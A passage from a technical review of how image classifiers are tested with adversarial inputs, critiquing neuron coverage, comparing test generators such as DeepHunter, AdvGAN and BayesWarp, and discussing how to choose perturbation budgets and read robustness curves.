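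α · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σₗ KL( activations in layer l ‖ uniform distribution )

L is the attack's usual loss, and α is its weight. The KL divergence is zero when all the neurons in a layer are equally active, so minimising it tends to make the less active neurons more active. The weight λ ranged from 0, which gives the ordinary attack, to 100,000.

A neuron counted as activated if its output, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 within its layer, exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 0.2, the original images activated an average of 23% of the neurons, and the altered images increased that figure by an average of 17% of its value. Attack success fell steadily as λ rose:

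| Weight λ on the coverage term | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 35% |

Almost any extra term would probably have reduced the attack's success, because it competes with the attack's objective. The table shows that pursuing coverage makes the attack less successful, but not that high coverage is itself harmful.

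The main analysis correlated coverage with each outcome across the suites. For success and evenness, there is one correlation for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds, or 64 in total. For realism there are also 64, from four networks, the same attacks and thresholds, and two metrics, the Inception Score and FID. The study left MNIST out of the realism analysis because both metrics are meant for natural images. It counted correlations of at least 0.7 as strong.

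| Outcome | Strong correlations in favour of coverage | Correlations of any strength against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Realism | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Evenness of predicted labels | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

These results are good evidence that neuron coverage is an unreliable guide to a suite's quality. The evidence that it makes suites worse is strongest for realism. A lower FID is better, so a negative correlation between coverage and FID would favour coverage, but the most negative of the 32 correlations was only −0.31. However, FID is unreliable for sets of 100 images.

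Harel-Canada and colleagues' case against coverage is weakest for evenness. They conclude that higher coverage leads to more biased predictions, but well over half of their 64 correlations between coverage and evenness are positive, though mostly weak.

Their evenness score also includes correct predictions, so it can be high simply because the attack was weak. This seems to have happened. The table shows all five cases in which coverage correlated strongly and positively with either success or evenness:

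| Network, attack and threshold | Correlation of coverage with success | Correlation of coverage with evenness |
|---|---|---|
| FCNet10, Carlini-Wagner, 0 | −0.67 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet121, Carlini-Wagner, 0 | −0.83 | 0.79 |
| FCNet5, PGD, 0.2 | −0.52 | 0.74 |
| FCNet10, Carlini-Wagner, 0.2 | 0.76 | −0.70 |
| FCNet10, Carlini-Wagner, 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.76 |

Wherever coverage was correlated with much greater evenness, it was also correlated with fewer successful attacks, and vice versa. We can therefore learn little from these correlations about how varied the wrong labels were.

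### The suite full of 8s

Harel-Canada and colleagues also investigated why raising coverage might favour some labels. At each of ten thresholds, they measured how many neurons 100 unaltered images of each MNIST digit activated, then ranked the digits from highest coverage (1) to lowest (10). The 8s had the best average rank, 2.1, and the 6s the worst, 8.6. An attack that tries to activate more neurons might therefore push images towards what the network recognises as an 8.

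They tested this on a suite of 300 digits, 30 of each, all of which the network had classified correctly. The attack raised coverage by about 40%, and 45% of the predictions on the altered images (135 of 300) were "8". The network therefore misclassified at least 105 of the 270 other digits as 8s. The digits 6, 1 and 9, which activated the fewest neurons, were among the least common predictions.

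The predictions were clearly uneven, although the printed evenness of 0.26 is below the possible minimum of 0.41. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment compares the altered digits only with the originals. Running the same attack without the coverage term would show whether the term caused the surplus of 8s.

The paper also questions whether maximum coverage is a sensible goal even if every neuron detects one clear feature. Suppose one neuron in a driving network detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single picture with a vehicle and a stop sign activates both neurons, so the suite reaches full coverage without testing a stop sign on an empty road.

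Two existing coverage-guided tools, DeepXplore and DeepTest, did no better. In the test suites they generated, only one correlation strongly supported using coverage. Many of their driving images were completely white but were still labelled with the original steering angle.

### What the three budgets reveal

The PGD budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 equal 25.5/255, 51/255 and 76.5/255, about three to ten times the common 8/255. If every pixel value changes by the full budget, the PSNR is 20, 14 and 10.5 dB. Sharif and colleagues found that L∞ changes of 0.1 made people classify CIFAR-10 images less accurately, even when the attack tried to keep the images readable. Some of the successes in these suites may therefore come from invalid images, and nobody checked the images by eye.

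The study varied ε but did not report success, realism or evenness separately for each value. Its correlations combine suites with different values of ε and λ and different target layers, so a relationship between coverage and success could partly reflect differences in ε.

More than half of the PGD correlations for realism were not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation budget, which keeps the images' realism within a narrow range and leaves less variation for coverage to explain. This explanation is reasonable, although their budgets are strict only compared with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit.

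The suites with λ at 0 come from ordinary PGD at three budgets. Comparing them would show directly how success, realism and evenness change with ε for eight networks. The team released its code and data, so the experiment would take fairly little effort. It would preferably include smaller budgets too.

### The reply from neuron path coverage

Aghababaeyan and colleagues raise similar doubts about neuron coverage. They cite studies in which coverage rose with the number of misclassified inputs when the suite included adversarial images, but not when all the inputs were natural. Some researchers responded by designing better measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes one that uses the joint distribution of a layer's outputs instead of counting neurons as on or off.

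*NPC* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) proposes neuron path coverage and tests it on suites made with Harel-Canada and colleagues' own tool. The measure is based only on the neurons that contributed to the model's answer. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the predicted label's score among the neurons of each layer, working backwards from the output. In each layer, the most relevant neurons join the "critical decision path" until their combined relevance exceeds a chosen share of the score. If the score is 10 and the share is 0.8, neurons join the path until their relevance adds up to more than 8.

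These neurons matter to the network's prediction. At the settings the team chose, switching off an image's path changed the prediction for at least 95% of training images on every network, while switching off all the other neurons changed it for at most 12.5%.

To measure coverage, the method groups the paths of the training images by predicted label and merges similar ones into a few typical paths per label. For a new image, it computes, layer by layer, how much its path overlaps with each typical path for the image's predicted label. The method divides the range of possible overlaps, from 0 to 1, into 200 bins, and coverage is the share of all bins that the suite fills.

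The table shows the correlation between this coverage and the evenness of the predicted labels. SVHN is a dataset of house numbers.

| Network | Suites of 100 images | Suites of 500 images |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5-layer network | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10, 12-layer network | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | −0.06 | 0.82 |
| SVHN, AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Ordinary neuron coverage had exactly zero correlation with evenness in every suite of 500, probably because coverage no longer differed from suite to suite.

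Path coverage succeeds at least partly because of how it is defined. An image can fill bins only for the label the model gives it. For one layer, with one typical path per label, 500 images that all receive the same label can fill at most 200 bins, while 50 images for each of ten labels can fill up to 500. Path coverage therefore tends to rise with evenness whether or not the paths capture anything important about the model's decisions. A suite of 100 images cannot reach the 200-bin limit, which may be one reason the correlation was less consistent for suites of that size.

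Xie and colleagues showed that a coverage measure can track the variety of predicted labels, but a tester can measure that variety directly from the predictions. In a separate experiment, they replaced up to 10% of a suite of 1,000 correctly classified images with misclassified ones, and path coverage generally rose as they replaced more images. They did not examine whether suites with higher path coverage look more realistic.

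They tried to include ImageNet by training a classifier on ten of its classes and running Harel-Canada and colleagues' tool on it. Every adversarial image received the same label, so evenness did not vary and they could not compute a correlation. The paper does not give the perturbation budgets for these images.

### Four generators at their default settings

Mzoughi and colleagues ran DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SINVAD on a LeNet-5 for MNIST, a VGG16 for CIFAR-10 and an EfficientNetB3 for ImageNet. For each dataset they used ten separate sets of 100 correctly classified seeds.

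DeepFault adapts a debugging technique that finds program lines that run more often in failed tests than in passed ones. It gives each neuron a suspicion score by comparing its activity on misclassified and correctly classified images. It then alters seed images, within an L∞ limit, to activate the highest-scoring neurons more strongly.

The study reports two success rates. One is the share of seeds for which a tool produced at least one misclassified image, and the other is the share of all generated images that the model misclassified. The study uses LPIPS to measure realism, although strictly LPIPS measures similarity to the seed.

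| Dataset | Tool | Seeds with a failure | Images misclassified | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepHunter | 71.4% | 38.2% | 0.45 |
| | DeepFault | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.17 |
| | AdvGAN | 99.1% | 99.1% | 0.12 |
| | SINVAD | 89.0% | 89.0% | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepHunter | 72.0% | 6.0% | 0.23 |
| | DeepFault | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.61 |
| | AdvGAN | 83.8% | 83.8% | 0.29 |
| | SINVAD | 52.3% | 80.2% | 0.56 |
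| ImageNet | DeepHunter | 34.0% | 2.3% | 0.22 |
| | DeepFault | 42.6% | 42.6% | 0.44 |
| | AdvGAN | 32.0% | 32.0% | 0.30 |
| | SINVAD | 100% | 100% | 0.94 |

DeepHunter's two rates differ greatly because it makes many images from each seed. On CIFAR-10, it found a failure for 72% of seeds but generated about 17 images per failure.

SINVAD's perfect success rate on ImageNet is meaningless, although it would rank SINVAD first if success rate were the only measure. Its autoencoder could not reproduce such complex images, and it generated invalid ones, some of them entirely black. The model under test has to give a black image some label, and that label will almost never match the seed's, so the image counts as a success.

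Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that finding more failures goes with less natural images. Ranking the four tools by success and by LPIPS shows where this holds. A rank correlation of 1 means that the tools with more failures always had less natural images, and −1 means the opposite:

| Dataset | Using seeds with a failure | Using images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
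| ImageNet | 0.8 | 1 |

The claim fits the ImageNet results well and the CIFAR-10 results less well. It fails on MNIST, where AdvGAN had both the most failures and the lowest LPIPS. With only four tools, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the perfect order seen on ImageNet even if success and LPIPS were unrelated. The four also include SINVAD, which produced invalid images.

### Differences in size between the tools

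Mzoughi and colleagues kept every tool at its default settings and left other settings to future work, so their comparison cannot show what happens when one tool makes larger changes. The tools differ in how they search, what they can change and how much they change it, and any of these could cause a difference in realism.

The study does report the average size of the changes, which it describes as an L2 norm. If the sizes are on the 0-to-1 scale, the typical change per pixel value (the root mean square), in steps of 1/255, was:

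| Tool | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 35 steps, 99.1% of seeds | 25 steps, 83.8% | 0.6 steps, 32.0% |
| DeepFault | 1.2 steps, 1.0% of seeds | 36 steps, 90.0% | 2.8 steps, 42.6% |
| DeepHunter | 23 steps, 71.4% of seeds | 21 steps, 72.0% | 6 steps, 34.0% |

The larger the changes AdvGAN and DeepFault make on a dataset, the more often they succeed, and DeepHunter nearly follows the same pattern. The paper attributes the low success on ImageNet to the dataset's complexity, but the much smaller changes there may be part of the reason.

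This calculation depends on the scale of the published sizes, which is uncertain because the printed formula does not match its description as an L2 norm. AdvGAN's LPIPS of 0.30 on ImageNet would also be surprisingly high for changes of less than one step, since the images in RAID averaged only 0.24 at a budget of 16/255. The paper also reports an infinite size for SINVAD on ImageNet, which must be a numerical error because pixel values have a fixed range.

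The study measures diversity as the standard deviation of the perturbation sizes and does not count wrong labels. By this measure SINVAD was the most diverse tool on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it also made by far the largest perturbations, and larger quantities usually have larger standard deviations. DeepHunter's perturbations varied more relative to their average size, with a standard deviation of 26% of the average on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10, compared with 15% and 17% for SINVAD.

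Running time also differed widely. On ImageNet, AdvGAN took 60 seconds per image, DeepFault took 743 and DeepHunter took 1,080, although DeepHunter took only about 2 seconds on MNIST.

### BayesWarp: changing only the parts that matter

BayesWarp, which Duan and colleagues published in June 2026, concentrates its changes on the parts of an image that most influence the model's prediction. It first computes a saliency map, which scores each pixel by that influence. It then keeps the top 10% of pixels, draws boxes around the clusters they form, and merges boxes that overlap or lie close together. The final region may cover at most 60% of the image.

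The search places a coarse grid over this region, chooses how much to lighten or darken each cell, and blends the changes smoothly between cells. The grid is 4×4 for ImageNet, 2×2 for CIFAR-10 and a single cell for MNIST. When progress stalls, the search also adds a little random noise to the image.

BayesWarp targets the wrong labels one at a time, starting with the one the model considers most likely. Let Cₜ be the model's confidence in the target label and C₀ its confidence in the original one. The search maximises

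f = w · Cₜ − (1 − w) · C₀, where w = Cₜ / (Cₜ + C₀)

The changing weight w cancels out of the objective, although Duan and colleagues describe it as a way to weaken the original label first and promote the target later. Substituting w gives f = (Cₜ² − C₀²) / (Cₜ + C₀) = Cₜ − C₀, which is the target's lead over the original label. For example, when C₀ is 0.90 and Cₜ is 0.05, the weighted and simplified formulas both give −0.85. This objective is similar to, but simpler than, the function in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

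BayesWarp uses Bayesian optimisation to choose each change. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, and the model predicts f for untried changes and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. BayesWarp then takes whichever of 32 random candidates has the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty, so it sometimes tries a change because little is known about it. Each seed gets 10,000 altered images. Dividing these equally among the wrong labels would give each label about 1,100 images on CIFAR-10 but only ten on ImageNet.

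### Removing the confinement

The most informative experiment lets BayesWarp change the whole image and leaves the rest of the method alone. The team used 100 seeds per dataset and measured resemblance to each seed with CLIP similarity. The table shows one network from each dataset:

| Network | Changes allowed | Seeds with a failure | Distinct wrong labels | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
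| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | critical region | 49% | 5.2 | 68 | 0.92 |
| | whole image | 26% | 4.3 | 145 | 0.77 |
| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | critical region | 100% | 8.3 | 67 | 0.93 |
| | whole image | 59% | 7.4 | 140 | 0.79 |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | critical region | 100% | 799 | 81 | 0.93 |
| | whole image | 46% | 214 | 213 | 0.73 |

On all six networks in the study, removing the confinement produced fewer failures, fewer distinct labels and less realistic images. A tester therefore does not always have to give up realism to get more varied errors, because the location of the changes can affect both.

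Part of the fall in label diversity comes from the smaller number of failures. But on VGG19, failures fell by about half, from 5,754 to 2,685, while the number of labels fell by nearly three quarters, to 214. Since 2,685 failures could easily have included far more labels, the errors must also have become more concentrated.

The definition of this label count does not make clear whether it covers one seed or all 100 together. Finding 799 wrong labels for a single photograph would be far more remarkable than finding them across 100.

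The experiment changes the permitted area, but the paper does not report the size of the perturbations in either version. If every pixel value in the permitted area changed by the same amount, expanding that area from 60% of the image to all of it would raise the L2 size by 29% and leave the L∞ size unchanged. The L2 increase would be greater if the starting area were smaller. The actual changes may not have been equal, so the larger FID could reflect the location of the changes, their size or both.

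The team also tried area limits of 40%, 60% and 80% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet18. Larger areas did not increase the number of distinct labels, but they did raise FID. This is the closest the study comes to testing perturbation strength, although the default setting already produced 8.3 labels, which left little room for improvement.

Another version of BayesWarp confined its changes as the full version does, but chose them at random instead of using the statistical model. On VGG19 it found only 32 distinct labels, while FID rose only from 81 to 94. If these figures are right, label diversity can fall sharply with little loss of realism. They need confirmation, though, because for all six networks the number of failures in this version is exactly 5% of the full version's, to the last printed digit. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce the same ratio six times, and the paper does not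 explain it, which is a reason for some caution about the whole set of results.

### BayesWarp and AutoAttack

Duan and colleagues also compared BayesWarp with AutoAttack, using 10,000 generated images for each method:

| Network | Method | Distinct wrong labels | FID | Change in accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | BayesWarp | 5.2 | 68 | +0.44 points |
| | AutoAttack | 3.2 | 266 | −2.03 points |
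| ResNet18 (CIFAR-10) | BayesWarp | 8.3 | 67 | +0.41 points |
| | AutoAttack | 4.6 | 384 | −2.27 points |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | BayesWarp | 763 | 90 | +0.74 points |
| | AutoAttack | 317 | 473 | −1.64 points |

The last column shows how each network's accuracy on ordinary test images changed after further training on the images the method produced.

BayesWarp did better on every measure, but the paper does not state AutoAttack's norm or ε, so readers cannot tell whether AutoAttack's high FIDs come from the method or from a large perturbation limit. The label counts are not a fair comparison either, because BayesWarp searches separately for each wrong label, while AutoAttack needs only one error per seed. Targeted PGD against each label, at a stated ε, would be a better baseline.

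BayesWarp's results also support the doubts about neuron coverage. On all six networks, it activated a smaller share of neurons than the coverage-guided tools it was compared with. On VGG19, the version in these tables activated 42% of neurons and a tool called NSGen activated 55%, but BayesWarp found a larger number of distinct wrong labels and its images had a lower FID.

### What BayesWarp counts as a failure

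BayesWarp counts any change in the model's prediction as a failure, whether or not the seed's label is still correct for the altered image. Duan and colleagues call these failures violations of stability and acknowledge that some may be confusions between closely related labels. This definition suits a test of whether the model's predictions are stable, but some of the altered images may be invalid, and the study did not ask people to label them.

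As a partial check, the team sorted the failures by CLIP similarity to the seed. For BayesWarp, 71% scored at least 0.8, 21% scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and 7% scored below 0.6. For the three coverage-guided tools, between 18% and 26% of each tool's failures scored below 0.6. BayesWarp therefore probably produces a smaller share of invalid images, but a high CLIP similarity does not guarantee that an image still fits the seed's label.

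The number of failures is also inflated. After the first wrong label, the search continues from the altered image in small steps and records every further image with a changed prediction, so thousands of failures from one seed may be near-copies of each other. The count of distinct labels is less affected, since a hundred near-copies with the same wrong label add only one to it.

The images may also become less effective at causing errors when saved. BayesWarp allows pixel values to go up to 10% beyond the normal range at either end, but an ordinary image file cannot store values darker than black or brighter than white. Testers should clip the values before saving, then check that the model still mislabels the images.

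## Choosing the perturbation strength for a test

Most published tests use perturbation budgets from earlier papers. The usual L∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Attacks on vision-language models commonly allow up to 16/255, although Khanmohammadi and colleagues used 8/255 in 2026.

### Where the customary budgets come from

Mądry and colleagues used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017 and published their models. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note that researchers then commonly tested new attacks on those models, which probably helped establish 8/255 as the standard budget. RobustBench adopted both of the usual L∞ budgets and also applied 8/255 to CIFAR-100.

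Croce and colleagues explain that they took these values from the literature, where researchers had chosen them to preserve the true label. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found no published reasons for the exact values. Both statements can be true, because preserving the label is a reason to choose a small budget but not to choose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) still describes the choice as arbitrary for each dataset.

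Researchers also reuse budgets that were chosen for other kinds of images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, studied 32×32-pixel medical scans at 4/255, which they call a common value for image data, citing RobustBench. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet photographs and 8/255 for 32×32-pixel photographs, and it has no medical scans.

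The RobustBench values are still the reference in 2026. For the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes, Scionis and colleagues add budgets of 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet. A shared budget is worth including in a test because it lets readers compare results from different papers, but the fact that papers share it doesn't show that it suits a particular model or set of images.

### How one budget can reverse a ranking

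Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single threshold, five for a few thresholds, and five for a wide range.

They then measured the errors of five small CIFAR-10 networks at three L∞ budgets. Converted to accuracy under attack, their results are:

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
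|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training produces the most accurate model at 1/255, but at 8/255 it is the least accurate of the four robust methods. If accuracy falls linearly between the measured points, the robust loss overtakes adversarial training at about 1.9/255. Researchers who tested only at 1/255 would therefore recommend adversarial training, while those who tested only at 4/255 would recommend the robust loss.

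Curves cross because models differ in how far images lie from their decision boundaries. Suppose half the images lie very close to one model's boundary and the other half very far from it, while all the images lie at a medium distance from another model's boundary. The first model is worse under small perturbations and better under large ones. Risse and colleagues prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two separate lists of budgets, they can construct a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget on the first list and worse at every budget on the second. Testing at a few extra budgets therefore cannot rule out a crossing between them, but it makes missing a large one less likely.

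Rankings of stronger models also change with the budget ε. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models at ten budgets. In L2, 17 of the CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and in L∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of these moves may mean little, since models with accuracy near zero can change places because of a few images. In L∞, they observed only one pair of models reverse order beyond the standard budget, so the L∞ ranking at that budget seems more stable than the number of moves suggests.

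### Robustness curves

A robustness curve plots a model's accuracy under attack against the perturbation budget. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed it in the equivalent form of an error curve. If d(x) is the size of the smallest change that makes the model mislabel image x, and N is the number of images, the accuracy at budget ε is

ρ(ε) = (number of images with d(x) > ε) / N

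An image that the model already mislabels has d(x) = 0. Suppose a model already mislabels one of five images, and the smallest changes that make it mislabel the other four are 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255. Its accuracy is 80% without an attack, 60% at 1/255, 40% at 3/255, 20% at 6/255 and 0% at 10/255.

The curve depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. Göpfert and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches or compresses the curve for a linear classifier with two labels, but for other classifiers it can also change the curve's shape. In one of their examples, every point lies at an L2 distance of 1 from a curved boundary. The L2 curve therefore falls from 100% to 0% in one step, while the L∞ curve falls in several steps.

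A model that withstands every L∞ change of up to 8/255 also withstands every L2 change of up to 8/255, because the L∞ size of a change is never larger than its L2 size. But 8/255 is only about 0.031, far below the usual L2 budget of 0.5, so the tester still needs a separate L2 curve.

A curve can also show that training has fitted a model to one budget. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of two models trained for a budget of 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond the distance the usual test checks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) similarly reports that robustness did not carry over from one budget to another.

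A model's true accuracy under attack cannot rise as the perturbation budget grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, but its measured accuracy can rise if the attack misses adversarial examples that exist. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a classifier of ballot images had a measured accuracy of 0% at 64/255 and 45.3% at 255/255. At that larger budget the attack may replace any image with any other, so the true accuracy must be zero for any model that uses more than one label. A tester can partly correct this error by counting the model as failing on a seed at every budget above the smallest one at which the attack succeeded.

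### Curves from ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

Minimum-norm attacks estimate d(x) directly, so one run gives a whole curve. Different attacks work best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the smallest successful change for each image. They call the result the attack frontier when it comes from running every attack in their pool at full length.

Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so they built ensembles that needed less, step by step. At each step, their program gave more computing time to the attack that moved the average curve furthest toward the frontier per additional pass through the model. This produced ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image, each extending the one before. On models not used to build them, the L∞ ensembles achieved 99.3% of the frontier's score with 4,000 passes and 99.6% with 12,000. The frontier is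 only the best result from the same pool, so a new kind of attack could still lower the true curve.

The ensembles have less of an advantage when a test uses a single standard budget. In L∞, they matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 new models at the RobustBench budgets, and the accuracies they found were on average 0.2 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's. AutoAttack is therefore still a good choice for testing a claim about robustness at 8/255 alone.

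The nested design can save time when a developer compares a new model with an established one. More passes can only lower a curve, so if the new model's curve after 4,000 passes lies below the established model's curve after 12,000, the developer can reject the new model at once. If the curves are close or cross, the developer can continue the same run.

### What the area under the curve hides

The area under a robustness curve summarises it in one number. Scionis and colleagues divide a model's area by that of a "defense frontier", an imaginary model that, on each image, resists attack as well as the best real model in the pool. They call the ratio the Defense Optimality Index. It requires no choice of ε, but it depends on the norm and on the other models in the pool. The model that ranked first in L∞ on CIFAR-10, with 88%, ranked 16th of 20 in L2, with 54%. Adding a better model to the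 pool could lower the other models' scores.

The area also doesn't show at which perturbation sizes one model is better than another. For the networks that Risse and colleagues tested, average accuracy between 1/255 and 8/255, again assuming straight lines between the measured points, is about 41% with the robust loss and 32% with adversarial training. But adversarial training is better below 1.9/255, so choosing by area gives the wrong model if the changes it faces will all be very small.

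McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, object that the plain area includes accuracy too low to be useful. They count the area only up to the budget at which accuracy falls below a minimum τ. If a user needs 55% accuracy, adversarial training is the better of the two methods above, because it stays above that level up to about 1.7/255 and the robust loss only up to about 1.4/255. In their experiment with τ = 70%, a CIFAR-10 model trained for an L2 budget of 0.5 scored higher than models trained for larger budgets, whose gains came mostly at accuracies below 70%.

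The minimum should come from the application. McCoppin and colleagues offer a default for C classes,

τ = 1/C + 0.5 · √( (1/C)(1 − 1/C) )

which gives 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for 1,000. A classifier that is right 1.7% of the time is better than guessing but hardly viable.

To calculate the area under the curve, they measure accuracy at increasing budgets, multiply the width of each step by the average accuracy at its two ends, and add the results. They advise using steps small enough to give a smooth curve. Any such summary should appear with the whole curve.

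### How far apart the classes are

A budget is too large if it lets an attack turn an image of one class into an image of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L∞ distance between two training images with different labels. The table converts their figures to steps of 1/255:

| Dataset | Usual budget | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
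|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 26 | 188 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 27 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 24 | 12 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of classes) | 1.3 | 46 | 23 |

The SVHN figure leaves out a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy picture, from a total of 73,257 images. Restricted ImageNet also had three duplicate pairs and two very noisy pictures. Without such exclusions, one mislabelled duplicate would reduce the distance to zero.

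A classifier can be both accurate and robust on these images if the perturbation is smaller than half the smallest distance between originals of different classes. Call that smallest distance 2r, and give every altered image the label of its nearest original. An image altered by less than r is still more than r from every original of another class, so it keeps the right label. With a budget above r, the image midway between the two closest originals of different classes can be reached from both, so any label the classifier gives it is wrong for one of them. Risse and colleagues place the start of this conflict at 2r, which is twice the correct value.

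In their measurements, the limit varied widely between datasets. The smallest distance for German traffic signs was 0.07, or about 18/255, so the limit, which is half of that, is only 9/255. The usual 8/255 is nearly at the limit for the signs but less than a third of it for CIFAR-10. They found a smallest distance of 0.27 for CIFAR-10 using only 10,000 images, while Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the full training set. More images can only reduce the minimum, so a small sample can make a budget look safer than it is.

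The distance between classes can rule out a perturbation budget, but it can't show that a budget is safe, because an attack can produce images unlike any in the dataset. People labeled some MNIST digits differently after changes of 0.3, well below the 0.37 in the table, and did the same for some CIFAR-10 images after changes of 8/255.

Class distance also does not determine how robust a model will be. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) made variants of MNIST with the same distance between classes and found that accuracy under attack differed among them. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class but even farther from the other images in its own class. A new image of this kind may be hard to classify even though the classes are well separated.

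The type of model can put a lower limit on the useful perturbation size than the data does. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes a task in which one class of images contains a vertical line and the other a horizontal line. The pixels are also slightly brighter, by an amount a, in the first class and slightly darker in the second. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, but only by their brightness. For images of 5×5 pixels and a = 0.02, an L2 change of 0.1 is enough to fool the best such classifier on every image, while turning a vertical line into a horizontal one takes a change of about 2.8. A budget of 0.5 would therefore be fair, because it is too small to turn one line into the other, but this classifier would score zero. To compare linear classifiers on this task, a tester has to include budgets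 below 0.1.

### Human checks and the attacker's limits

The most direct way to set an upper limit is to have people check whether the label still holds on the images the attack produced. The tester can decide in advance what share of the failures must be valid, for example 90%, and use the largest budget that meets that requirement. The sample must be large enough to support the decision. If people check 50 images and find them all valid, up to about 6% of the rest could still be invalid, at the 95% confidence level.

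In a security test, the attacker's circumstances may require a smaller maximum perturbation than legibility alone would. *Busting the Paper Ballot* judged changes to ballot images imperceptible up to 8/255, noticeable from 16/255 and easy to detect at 32/255. One of its models still classified half the images correctly at 16/255. If officials would reject a visibly altered ballot, failures at 32/255 are little evidence of danger from a hidden attack, even if the vote is still legible. An attacker who has to print the ballot also needs a minimum perturbation size, because a change of 1/255 would probably not survive printing and scanning.

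Sometimes one number cannot describe the attacker's limits. An L1 budget, for example, allows a few large changes or many small ones. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the L1 budget and added a cap on the change to each pixel value. They lowered the cap to find the tightest one that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. This tightest cap ranged from 2/255 to 32/255 across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model. With these caps, the largest change to a pixel value was typically 80% smaller than without a cap.

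A tester could use the same rule to choose ε, taking the smallest value that preserves most of the attack success found at a larger one. The attack must stay within this limit while it searches. Shirian and colleagues found that clipping images to the limit only after the search, rather than throughout it, could lower the success rate by up to 88 percentage points.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* proposes choosing ε to reach a target success rate η, where

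η(ε) = 1 − (accuracy under attack at ε) / (accuracy without an attack)

If a model is 90% accurate without an attack and 45% accurate at a perturbation budget ε of 3/255, the attack halves its accuracy, so the success rate η is 50%. Choosing ε to reach a target η avoids budgets at which nearly every attack fails or succeeds, so it is useful for comparing attacks or training methods. But a robust model may reach the target only at a budget that makes many images invalid. If each model has its own ε, the success rates are equal by design, so the tester has to compare the budgets instead.

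### Easy and hard seeds

Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, show that source photographs differ widely in how often their altered versions fool a second model. As in Ozbulak's transfer study of wrong labels, they attacked 19,025 ImageNet photographs and tested the altered images across 42 ordered pairs of models, formed from seven models. For 3,445 photographs, no altered version fooled a second model, while for about 1,213, altered versions did so in more than 25 pairs. Nearly half of the photographs also changed label for at least one model after ordinary noise or a change of contrast within the same L∞ limit of 38/255.

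The model's own probabilities help to identify the easy seeds. Ozbulak and colleagues divide the second-highest probability by the highest. If a model gives "cat" 50% and "dog" 40%, the ratio is 0.8, and the image is probably easy to attack. With 95% and 1%, the ratio is about 0.01. The correlation between this ratio and the L∞ size of the perturbation was −0.63. For PGD images made on one vision transformer and tested on a larger one, the groups compared as follows:

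| Seeds | Average share that fooled the second model | Average L∞ size |
|---|---|---|
| Highest tenth by ratio (easy) | 72.8% | 0.04 |
| All | 44.7% | 0.06 |
| Lowest tenth by ratio (hard) | 27.5% | 0.07 |

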